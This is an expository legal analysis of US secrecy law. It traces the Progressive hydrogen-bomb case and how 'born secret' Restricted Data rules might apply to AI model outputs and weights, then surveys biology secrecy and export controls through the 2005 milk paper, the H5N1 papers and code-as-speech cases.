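The lawsuit made other people curious, and the *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter, Joe Manning, to look for the secret in public libraries. It printed his articles on April 30 and May 1. The defence also found that the government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports, which had been on open shelves in the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. Both sides agreed in writing that one of the reports revealed all three concepts the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

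The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he refused on June 15. In a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he held that an accidental release does not put information in the public domain. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports. He found the *Sentinel* articles too vague and speculative to reveal the key concept.

Warren relied on an earlier ruling for the meaning of "public domain". Under that ruling, classified information becomes public only when the government officially discloses it. That court reasoned that readers treat a reporter's guess as uncertain but believe an official in a position to know. As Oakes explains, the ruling concerned a book by a former CIA officer who had signed secrecy agreements. Morland and the editors had signed no such agreements, so it is doubtful whether the rule should have applied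 to them.

In September another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that described how the bomb works. An injunction against *The Progressive* could no longer protect much, and the government gave up the case. It also asked the courts to declare the dispute moot and to keep some of the legal papers secret permanently. The magazine wanted a ruling and opposed the request, as it explained that November in *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The appeals court dismissed the appeal without deciding whether Warren had been right. The magazine printed Morland's article in November 1979, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The injunction had delayed it by about six months.

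The Progressive injunction is a weak precedent. Mark and Scher call the case the only one in which a court directly addressed born secrecy, and they think it unclear whether the Supreme Court would have upheld the injunction. A district judge's opinion does not bind other judges. Warren also decided only what the government was likely to prove, and he relied on affidavits and ruled within three weeks of the lawsuit. Mark and Scher add that judges in 1979 had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, and they expect a court to want similarly hard evidence before it stops anyone from publishing AI research.

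### Was the lawsuit worth bringing?

Critics of the injunction can point out that several people found the information independently. Manning searched ordinary libraries, and Hansen worked without a clearance. Warren replied that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, some 26 years after the first American test, so the information could not have been easy to obtain. But he also said that a country needs advanced industry and skilled scientists to build one. The small number of hydrogen-bomb states may therefore reflect how hard the weapon is to build, and it is weak evidence of how well governments had kept the idea secret.

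A better defence of the injunction is that a delay can be valuable even when a secret is bound to come out. Warren made this point too, citing Germany's failure to get its V-1 and V-2 weapons working soon enough to change the course of the Second World War. But a court order against one magazine delays disclosure only if nobody else publishes. In this case the delay lasted about six months, during which the dispute itself prompted other people to search for the secret.

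The lawsuit also confirmed that Morland was right. Foreign governments learned from sworn statements by cabinet members and laboratory directors that his article described real American weapons. Without the lawsuit, they would have seen only a freelance writer's article with technical errors and no official comment. The parties' agreement in June confirmed that there were three essential concepts, and the version of Warren's second opinion published in the law reports names them.

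In the government's defence, silence would also have had a drawback. A foreign weapons laboratory could have checked Morland's physics itself, so the ideas may have mattered more to it than official confirmation. Officials also could not have known in March that they would lose control of the information by September.

The failure may also be an argument for better procedures. *The First Amendment and the End of the World* (Harris, 2007) proposes letting the government seize and restrict only the most dangerous kinds of information. Officials would need a warrant first, and a court would quickly review the seizure afterwards. This might avoid months of publicity, but it would not stop a second person from working out the same facts.

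### When a model's answer might be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act could already apply to language models. If a model tells a user how to build a nuclear weapon, they write, the answer may communicate Restricted Data even if the model assembled it from public sources. They see a high chance that a court would impose liability for such an answer, and add that federal officials who suspect a problem could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs.

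The definition of Restricted Data supports the first step, because it covers all data on weapon design regardless of who or what produced them. The answer could also contain errors and still qualify, since Bethe classed parts of Morland's article as Restricted Data despite its errors. The case gives less support than Zhang and Henderson suggest. They describe Morland's information as publicly available, but Warren found that one essential concept was not public. A model that works out an unpublished concept for itself is in much the same position as Morland, while one that only repeats and arranges published facts is less able to reveal a secret.

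Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the danger is real. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, Khlaaf argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so a filter for nuclear secrets is pointless if the model never saw any. Morland's article is a counterexample of sorts, because he described the secret without having seen it. Only tests can settle whether a particular model can do the same, and the people who run those tests need to know the right answer.

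### Open and closed models

For a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's service, Zhang and Henderson think only the outputs might be born secret, because the developer can filter them. For an open model, whose weights anyone can download, they think the weights themselves might be secret as soon as training encodes the information in them. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

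This distinction makes practical sense but fits the statute poorly. The Act makes data secret because of their subject, whether or not anyone can access them. An output filter therefore does not change the status of information in the weights, just as locking a secret document in a safe does not declassify it. If training can encode Restricted Data, a closed model might contain them too.

The filter matters because the main offence is communicating the data, and possession alone is not enough. A developer that keeps the weights private and blocks dangerous answers has communicated little or nothing to the public, whereas publishing the weights gives everyone who downloads them all the data they contain.

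It is also unclear when weights "contain" a secret. A model might have memorised a weapon concept, or might be able to derive one by reasoning and running calculations when a user asks. In the second case the developer has released an ability, which is closer to training a physicist than to publishing a document. Zhang and Henderson recognise the problem and want the government to test both open models and AI systems that can do research on their own.

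### Who would be liable, and for what state of mind

A model is not a legal person, so any defendant would be a person or a company. Zhang and Henderson focus on the developer. The developer of a closed model also runs the service that sends the answer, but someone else may run the copy of an open model that produces it, in which case prosecutors would have to treat the earlier release of the weights as the developer's crime. A user who passes the answer on with the required state of mind could also commit the offence.

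That requirement is the biggest difficulty for their theory. Few developers intend to injure the United States, so prosecutors would have to show the developer had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data to injure the country or to help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think this would be fairly easy to show. In their reading, Warren assumed the editors had the required state of mind once he had found the information harmful. They add that developers have publicly predicted such risks. Anthropic, for example, warned in October 2024 that advanced models might soon pose real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

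Warren said little about how he reached this finding, but the Energy Department had twice warned the editors directly that a specific article contained Restricted Data and that printing it would help foreign nations. A developer's general forecast about future models is much weaker evidence because it does not identify any data, user or foreign nation that would benefit.

The wording of the Atomic Energy Act also favours the developer. The Espionage Act provision in the Pentagon Papers case covered information that "could be used" to injure the country, while the Atomic Energy Act requires reason to believe that the data "will" be used that way. In a criminal trial the government would have to prove this to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Warren needed to find only a reasonable likelihood of success to grant the preliminary injunction.

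A developer would be at greater legal risk once it knew, from its own tests or from the Energy Department, that its model gave accurate answers about weapon design. Its position would then resemble that of *The Progressive* after the first telephone call, and officials could ask for an injunction if it refused to act. This gives developers a reason to avoid careful testing, because the results could be evidence of what they had reason to believe. Ignorance is not a complete defence, though, since a court can also consider what the company should have inferred from the facts it had.

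Companies can hardly run such tests alone, because they do not know which answers are secret. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* gives this as the reason for working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency kept some information classified but supplied example prompts, from which Anthropic generated hundreds of test questions for a filter. In preliminary tests, the filter caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. A court might treat the filter as evidence that the company did not expect to help anyone build a weapon, or treat the 5.2% of weapons queries it missed as evidence that the company knew some answers would get through.

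Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and set up a process that small developers can use as well as large ones. They also wonder whether restricting information is the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to focus on restricting later steps in building a weapon, such as obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium.

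### What the Act leaves to the states

Zhang and Henderson also argue that the Atomic Energy Act may prevent states from regulating nuclear information. Federal law overrides state law when Congress has taken over a whole field, and they say the Act contains no savings clause, which would preserve state powers. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped create. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it.

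Their conclusion is plausible for a state law that tells developers which nuclear facts to withhold, because such a law would duplicate the federal government's job. It is less plausible for a law that makes a developer pay after a disaster. Although the federal government controls nuclear safety, the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Act did not stop a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law against the operator of a plutonium plant. A court could treat liability for an AI model's role in an attack the same way.

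In either case, the argument applies only to nuclear information. SB 1047 also covered chemical and biological weapons, and the definition of Restricted Data would not have displaced those parts of the bill.

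## What US secrecy law reaches in biology

US law has no counterpart to the Atomic Energy Act for biology. Officials who want to keep a biological finding secret can classify information that belongs to the government, hold back a patent application, control who handles dangerous pathogens, or attach conditions to research funding. These powers depend on the researcher's situation, such as having a federal contract or possessing listed viruses, and none applies solely because a finding is dangerous.

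### Classifying the government's own biology

Congress has left classification almost entirely to presidential orders, with nuclear information as the main exception, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The current rules, in President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), set four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or the information must have been produced by or for the government. It must belong to one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

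Information about dangerous biology easily fits the order's categories, but most of it fails the ownership condition. If a virologist at a private institute discovers how to make a disease deadlier, the government does not own the finding, so no official can classify it. Obtaining a copy would not give the government that power, because the order defines "control" as the authority of the agency where the information originated to regulate access to it.

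The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. The government made a similar argument about Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article in 1979, but the order covers only the government's own compilations. An outsider could therefore publish a survey of published virology papers even if an agency had classified its own survey of the same papers.

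Even when the government owns the information, officials may not classify basic research that is "not clearly related to the national security". The word "clearly" favours openness, but officials could still classify basic work on a recognised weapons agent. They must also set a date or event for declassification, normally within 25 years, a limit that does not apply to Restricted Data.

The order does cover some outside researchers. A contractor or grantee who believes that information they produced needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. This duty begins only if the researcher recognises the danger, and the agency must still show that the government owns or controls the result or that the researcher produced it for the government. This is easy to show for a contract to develop an army vaccine, but harder for an ordinary university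 grant, because the university usually owns what its scientists discover.

The order was still in force in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). In March 2025 President Trump told agencies to check whether they were classifying too much, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) reported on this review that June, but Trump left Obama's order in place. A president could rewrite the order without asking Congress, but probably could not extend it to biologists with no government ties. An order making private research secret would face the same objection as President Truman's 1952 order seizing private steel mills, which the Supreme Court ruled against because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power.

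The health department, which funds most federal medical research, had no power of its own to classify information until December 10, 2001. President Bush granted it that power in the White House's *Designation Under Executive Order 12958* (2001), after letters containing anthrax had killed five people that autumn. The health secretary can classify information as "Secret", the middle of three levels, which covers information whose disclosure could cause serious damage to national security. A department spokesman expected to classify only a "narrow subset" of documents, mostly about bioterrorism and the country's readiness for an attack, according to KFF Health News' *Bush Gives HHS Secretary Power to Classify Information as Secret*. Obama renewed the authority in 2009 in a list published alongside his new executive order. The authority lets the department protect its own plans but gives it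 no power over papers that outsiders write.

### Directive 189 and university research

National Security Decision Directive 189, a 1985 policy, makes classification the means of restricting federally funded basic research. It came out of a dispute about foreign students. In the early 1980s the Defense Department tried to limit the technical information that foreigners could hear in classrooms and at conferences. The National Academy of Sciences replied in a report that openness makes the country safer in the long run, and President Reagan then issued the directive.

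The directive, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, covers "fundamental research", meaning basic or applied science whose results are ordinarily published and shared. It excludes proprietary research and industrial product development. A university study of how a virus infects cells therefore qualifies, but a drug company's confidential work on a product does not.

Agencies must consider classification before they award a grant, so biologists can usually learn about secrecy while still negotiating the funding, and can turn the money down. Agencies must also review existing grants periodically. The Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001, weeks after the anthrax letters.

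Directive 189 binds agencies, not scientists, and a later president can withdraw it. It makes an exception for statutes, so it would not block a secrecy law for biology. Without such a law, the directive makes it hard for agencies to create an informal category of "sensitive" research that is unclassified but that scientists may not publish. Some officials wanted such a category after 2001.

### Secrecy through the patent office

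The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can make a private biologist's idea secret even if the government paid for none of the work. *Information Restriction and Control Regimes*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2004 study of biology and terrorism, describes this Act and the Atomic Energy Act as the only two exceptions to the rule that classification applies just to government work.

Patent applicants must explain their inventions to the patent office. If officials conclude that publishing an application would harm national security, the government must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The mildest orders only forbid exporting the information, and the strictest forbid any disclosure and require secure storage. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it. An inventor who knowingly violates an order can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors who comply can claim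 compensation for losses the order causes.

The Invention Secrecy Act affects biologists only if they apply for a patent. A scientist can publish a finding in a journal and still apply for a US patent up to a year later, when a secrecy order could no longer keep the finding secret. A company can skip the patent and keep its method as a trade secret. Many dangerous findings cannot be patented. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that nobody can patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA merely by isolating it, and an observation about how a virus spreads in nature is not an invention either.

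A secrecy order also does not restrict a second scientist who has the same idea independently and never applies for a patent, whereas a born-secret rule would.

### Why the select agent rules leave knowledge alone

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register with the government to possess, use or transfer any of them, and the government screens the people who will have access. Registered laboratories must secure their samples and get approval before certain high-risk experiments. Unlike grant conditions, these rules bind private laboratories that take no federal money.

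All these duties concern the physical agent. A person barred from handling anthrax bacteria can still read any published paper about them. A scientist who leaves a registered laboratory loses access to the samples but keeps the knowledge, and has made no promise of secrecy comparable to the one a nuclear clearance requires. The rules cover some genetic material because a laboratory could use it to produce a listed virus, but they don't cover the same sequence as text. The government can refuse permission for an experiment, but once it has approved one, the rules don't let it block the resulting article.

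The secrecy provision in the select agent statute mainly stops federal agencies from releasing details such as which laboratory holds which pathogen. That information would help someone steal a pathogen but not understand it.

In *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, Gillum (2025) criticises American oversight for focusing on materials and laboratory access when researchers now store DNA sequences digitally, run some experiments on laptops and easily send data across borders. Gillum adds that the list does not include every pathogen, and that a routine experiment on a common bacterium can unexpectedly make it more harmful. A programme built around a list of organisms will miss that result unless someone in the laboratory notices it.

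The program's material controls are still useful because they make theft and careless transfers less likely and add an obstacle for someone who has read how a pathogen works but cannot get a sample. However, the program does not require AI developers to withhold anything, because building a model that can explain a listed virus does not involve possessing the virus.

### What the government can ask of researchers it pays

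Researchers who accept a grant accept its terms, so a funding agency can require things of them that it could not require of people it doesn't fund, such as advance notice of risky results or a plan for communicating them. In 2006, the Congressional Research Service listed a stronger option for Congress, requiring funding agencies to review research either before funding it or before the scientists published it.

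The 2026 federal policy on high-risk research does not impose a general review before publication, and a scientist whose risk plan includes warning a journal can still publish. This approach is more consistent with Directive 189 than a veto over publication would be. A veto could also cause a university to lose its usual exemption from export controls, which does not cover research subject to government review before publication.

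The Constitution limits the conditions an agency can attach to funding. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even if it could have refused them the benefit. The doctrine is hard to apply because every grant restricts something. In 1991 the Supreme Court let the government forbid federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion, reasoning that the government was only deciding what its own programme would pay for. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule made them profess a belief as their own and so went beyond the work the government was funding.

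A federal judge applied the prior restraint doctrine to medical research in 1991. The National Institutes of Health had offered Stanford University a contract to study an artificial heart device, but the contract required the researchers to get approval before publishing preliminary results. Stanford refused, and the agency chose another institution. The judge held that the clause was an unconstitutional prior restraint and was too vague, since it let officials block findings merely because the findings might mislead the public.

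This was one trial court's decision about a device with no obvious military use. A court would be more likely to uphold a clause that covered only a funded project, described a specific biological danger and gave officials a short deadline. A clause that let an agency veto everything a laboratory published, including work that a charity had paid for, would be much closer to the rule the Supreme Court rejected in 2013.

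Grant conditions also do not cover work that someone else funds. The National Institutes of Health has biosafety guidelines for research that combines or synthesises genetic material, but Gillum notes that they do not bind every institution. Industrial laboratories often follow workplace-safety standards and their own policies. A May 2025 presidential order against dangerous gain-of-function research at first left its main terms undefined. Gillum reported after the order that some researchers were rewriting proposals in vague language to avoid review, while others abandoned projects or took them abroad.

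### The milk paper of 2005

In 2005 Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, wrote a paper about a hypothetical terrorist attack that used botulinum toxin to contaminate the American milk supply. The paper also proposed ways the government and the dairy industry could prevent such an attack. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted it and planned to publish it online on May 30.

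Months before the announcement, Wein had sent an earlier draft to the office of Stewart Simonson, the health department's assistant secretary for emergency preparedness. On May 25 the journal announced the paper to reporters and offered them an advance copy. Simonson said he learned of the paper the following evening. The next morning he wrote to Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, asking the journal not to publish it. He wrote that the paper was a "road map for terrorists", according to the Associated Press' *Officials delay research paper*.

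The journal postponed publication that day. "We made a request," Simonson told Cohen (2005), in *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper*. "There wasn't anything coercive." He accepted that the general idea was already well known but objected to the amount of detail. He realised the dispute would probably attract more readers to the paper, but thought the request was worth making.

By then the health department had been able to classify information for more than three years. That power did not cover the paper, because the government had neither produced nor commissioned it, and holding a draft did not give the government control of the contents. The select agent rules did not apply either, since Wein and Liu had modelled an attack mathematically, which required no toxin, so Simonson had to persuade the journal.

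The delay kept little from the public. Reporters already had access to the paper, and on May 30 the *New York Times* printed an opinion article by Wein that described the study in some detail. The journal published the paper on June 28, four weeks late and "as originally accepted", McCook reported in *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*.

Alberts argued in an accompanying editorial that publishing analyses of terrorism can make the country safer. He and the paper's authors said that much of the information was easy to find online, and Wein thought publication would pressure officials who had been slow to protect the food supply. Simonson still disagreed (Check 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*). The Congressional Research Service reports that he said the health department would have to deal with the consequences if the academy was wrong.

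The complaint about who decides is fair. The journal had put the paper through a special security review, under a policy that leading scientific journals had adopted in 2003, but its editors would not have had to deal with an attack. The health department also had its own interest, because the paper drew attention to a weakness that the government had not fixed. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, concluded that journals needed clearer guidelines. Alberts suggested the case to a new federal advisory board on biosecurity, which was to hold its first meeting two days after publication.

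*Scientific American* had complied with a similar request from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1950. But a statute with severe criminal penalties backed the commission's request, and none backed Simonson's letter.

### Why biology never became born secret

When Congress made nuclear information secret in 1946, the government was protecting a weapon it had just built and meant to keep building. It gave up its biological weapons when President Nixon ended the offensive programme, and by 1970 the programme's centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland had stopped weapons work. The programme had been a small part of federal biology and so secretive that most life scientists had little contact with it. The National Academies found that biologists, unlike nuclear physicists, had no established habit of working with security agencies.

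Biology is also much bigger than the fields where secrecy has worked. The National Academies compared it with nuclear physics and with cryptography, the study of codes. In the late 1980s the government tried to make cryptographers submit their papers to the National Security Agency, but settled for an informal arrangement in which many submit them voluntarily. The leading cryptography journal published only about 20 papers a year, and conferences added about 125. The American Society for Microbiology alone published about 6,000 papers a year in 11 journals, and by some estimates there were at least 10,000 life-science journals worldwide.

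These figures are more than twenty years old, and AI could now screen thousands of papers cheaply. But someone would still have to decide which flagged papers to suppress, and many of their authors work outside the United States.

Biology also has no scarce material comparable to plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because pathogens occur in nature and reproduce. Every country that had obtained the bomb by 2004 needed a state programme to do it. By contrast, researchers in New York State assembled working poliovirus in 2002 from material ordered from a supplier. Eckard Wimmer, who led the work, said it proved that terrorists could make such an agent without access to the microbe.

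The best argument for a biological secrecy law is that controlling information may matter more when materials are easier to get. It was already late for such a law when people began making this argument. Scientists had published the genome of the plague bacterium in 2001 and that of the anthrax bacterium by 2003, and a statute could not have made either secret again.

Medicine needs much of the same knowledge. Doctors and drug companies use findings about how diseases spread and resist treatment, whereas few people outside the nuclear weapons programme had a reason to want bomb designs published. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers in 2013 reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not stop. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment existed, which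 greatly limited the number of groups that could work on one. When other laboratories received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins did not work. Wider access might have revealed sooner that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

### Could Congress define a narrow core?

Lewis and colleagues argue that no "bright lines" separate biological information that is useful only for harm from information that is safe to share. A finding about how a common drug works might help someone make a pathogen resistant to it. The danger also depends on who is likely to misuse the information, since a hostile government may have the equipment to exploit a finding that would be useless to a lone terrorist. It can grow, for instance, when a laboratory technique becomes cheaper.

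This is a strong argument against making a whole field secret, as Congress did with nuclear science, but a weaker one against restricting a short list of the most dangerous information. Laws often set a firm cutoff for something that varies gradually, as speed limits do, even though some cases near the cutoff end up on the wrong side. Lewis and colleagues themselves think regulated activities need clear boundaries, and they worry about some findings more than others. They consider a modified smallpox virus that escapes vaccines a possible threat to civilisation, and the botulinum toxin more a potential terror weapon than a global catastrophe.

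Nuclear secrecy is also narrower in practice than on paper, since officials concentrate on detailed designs and presume that basic science is open. Obama's order makes a comparable distinction for all weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, by letting officials keep "key design concepts" secret for longer than most other information. Officials evidently think they can recognise such concepts in the government's own files. In his complaint about the milk paper, Simonson likewise accepted discussion of the threat and objected only to the detail.

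The harder problem is applying a narrow definition to private scientists. Someone designing a nuclear weapon knows from the start that the work concerns weapons. The Australian researchers who modified mousepox learned that the virus could overcome vaccination only when they saw the result. Under a born-secret statute, that result would already have been illegal to share while they were still working out what it meant, perhaps even with a colleague they needed to consult. Other scientists at the same institution thought the outcome could have been predicted, so a duty to assess the risk before starting might have identified it.

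Congress would also have to publish the definition, since people cannot obey a criminal law they are not allowed to read. If the definition were vague, it would frighten researchers away from useful work. More precise wording could show an attacker what to look for. As a precedent for this second danger, Lewis and colleagues cite American concern about bioterrorism, which prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Drafters could reduce the risk by describing the harmful ability in general terms and leaving the details to a classified guide, as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons. But private biologists without a clearance could not read that guide, so they would need an official they could consult before publishing.

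## Export licensing and the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Export controls can apply to a private biologist's know-how even if the government did not fund the work and the biologist never applies for a patent. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department requires licences for sending certain goods, software and information abroad. The regulations stop covering most information once it is published, so they restrict a company's confidential laboratory manual more tightly than a journal article.

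### What counts as exporting knowledge

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of items that may need a licence. The biological entries mostly follow lists agreed by the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate their export rules to keep chemical and biological weapons from spreading. The group had 43 members when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the American entries. At a meeting in July 2022, the group added four naturally occurring marine toxins and dropped cholera toxin, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023).

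The American list covers pathogens, toxins and equipment, as well as "technology", meaning the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Instructions for producing a listed bacterium count as technology. Whether a company needs a licence to send them depends on the item and the destination.

Releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* calls this a "deemed export" and treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation can count as a release, because the Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* covers spoken as well as written exchanges. Green card holders and refugees do not count as foreign persons. The University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)* explains that a foreign researcher can operate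 a controlled instrument on campus without a licence but may need one to receive the technology behind it.

Most academic biology is exempt from these rules. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified information is exempt once the public can get it and freely pass it on, for instance from a library, an open conference or a website. A manuscript is exempt as soon as its author sends it to a journal for publication, even if the editors are abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* also excludes research results that researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. This exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks the draft for its own confidential data, but not while the government has a right to block publication.

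### The same protocol in a company's files and in a journal

If a vaccine company in Boston finds a better way to grow a listed bacterium and keeps the protocol as a trade secret, it can show the protocol to an American employee without a licence. Emailing it to a factory abroad is an export, and so is explaining it to a colleague in Boston who is a foreign citizen without a green card. Either may require a licence, depending on the country, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

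The company then decides to publish. Its scientists can send the manuscript to a journal in London without a licence. Once the article appears, these rules no longer restrict who receives the protocol, although its wording has not changed. A university laboratory's results are exempt while it intends to publish them, but the rules apply if it decides to keep them confidential.

The exemption for published information makes little sense as biosecurity, because publication gives the protocol to the largest number of people who might misuse it. It makes more sense as trade policy, because export controls are meant to keep useful technology from particular countries and buyers, and refusing a licence achieves nothing if the buyer can read the same protocol in a library. The exemption also avoids a constitutional problem, since requiring a licence to publish would be a prior restraint.

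The Commerce Department has made two exceptions by regulation. It still controls some published encryption software and files posted online that are ready to load into a machine that makes a gun. The department could try to write a similar exception for information about a dangerous virus. A court would then have to decide whether the government may require a licence for a scientific article.

### The bird flu papers

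In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious among laboratory mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003, although doctors probably miss many mild cases. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion using a different method. The US government had funded the work. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

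The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board was willing to accept shortened papers, although Lewis and colleagues summarise its recommendation as advice not to publish.

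Neither the board nor the health department, which relayed the request, could compel the journals to comply. Vanzant had described this weakness in *Dangerous Minds* before the dispute, noting that under voluntary review the board only advises and the government cannot stop publication. Officials had funded the research as open science instead of classifying it. American export rules exempted manuscripts being sent to a journal. A government lawyer could have asked a court for an injunction but would have had no statute like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on, and *Nature* had its headquarters in London.

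The journals delayed publication while they discussed how scientists with a legitimate need could still get the omitted details. Export control made such sharing harder. If Kawaoka's university had agreed to withhold the details, the details would no longer have qualified as freely publishable research. The university might then have needed licences to share them with flu laboratories in some of the countries where H5N1 was circulating.

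In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had explained that the modified virus was less deadly to the animals than early reports suggested, and the board had heard more about how the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

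The board's request delayed the papers by about as long as the 1979 injunction delayed Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article, without a lawsuit. The request worked only because editors and scientists cooperated. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument over publication largely unresolved. Opponents of publication feared that the sequences of the modified viruses would make it much easier to create a harmful strain. Supporters replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in birds.

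Vanzant suggests a law modelled on the Invention Secrecy Act, which would require biologists to submit papers to an agency that could issue secrecy orders. Vanzant doubts that Congress has the constitutional authority to pass such a law, because the Invention Secrecy Act rests on Congress's power over patents. That doubt seems overstated, since the Atomic Energy Act applies to private researchers who never seek a patent, and Congress could probably rely on its power over commerce. Vanzant also raises the more practical objection that a scientist who disagrees with the agency can post the paper online.

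### The Dutch export licence

Unlike the American board, the Dutch government claimed a legal power to stop Fouchier's paper. European Union rules required a licence to send controlled technology out of the Union. Dutch officials decided that the manuscript contained controlled information about a listed virus, and that Fouchier therefore needed a licence to send it to the editors of *Science* in Washington. He at first planned to send it without one, at the risk of prosecution, but then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012.

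Erasmus went to court anyway to establish that it had not needed an export licence. The European rules exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", but in September 2013 a district court in Haarlem held that neither exemption applied. The rules define basic research as work not primarily directed towards a practical aim, and the court thought that Fouchier's group had a practical aim in finding out how the virus could become transmissible through the air. The court accepted that the group had used published techniques, but held that its choices in combining them had produced something new, so the manuscript was not already public. The US government had made a similar argument about Morland's use of public sources in 1979.

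The Dutch case shows how much depends on the wording of an exemption. In the United States, a manuscript is exempt because its author intends to publish it. The European public-domain exemption covers only information that is already available, so a new result doesn't qualify. The European exemption for basic research, as the Haarlem court read it, would exclude much medical research, since most virologists hope their work will help prevent disease. The European Society for Virology complained to the European Commission that the ruling would hamper research on infectious diseases.

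In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the 2013 ruling without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. The court held that Erasmus no longer had a legal interest in the question because it had received the licence it applied for. The Haarlem court's reasoning has no authority as a precedent, but the appeals court did not reject it. A Dutch scientist with a similar paper would still have to ask the export authorities.

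### When computer code is speech

American courts have ruled on export licences for computer code, but never on one for a biology paper. The code cases are relevant to AI because a model's weights, like a program, are a file that a computer runs.

In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish strong encryption software because it treated posting the software online as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program's source code, the version that people write and read. A divided appeals panel in California ruled for him in 1999, as the Third Circuit describes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The panel found that source code counted as expression because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. It struck down the licensing rule as a prior restraint because officials had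 almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no assurance of prompt review by a judge. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still cite the opinion, although it is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules so he could post encryption programs for a course. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, comparing it to a musical score that only trained people can read. But because code also makes computers do things, the court applied intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rule was valid.

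A third appeals court applied the same test in 2001 to a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. It upheld a federal ban on distributing such programs because the ban targeted what the code did, not any idea it expressed. It also held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech in themselves.

### The printable gun files

In 2013 the State Department used export rules to tell Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down computer files for printing a plastic pistol, because foreigners could download them. The company sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let it publish while the case continued, saying that the possible harm to national security outweighed the company's interest. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued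 to prevent it. In 2020 the Commerce Department took over responsibility for the files, under rules that include the exception for ready-to-print files.

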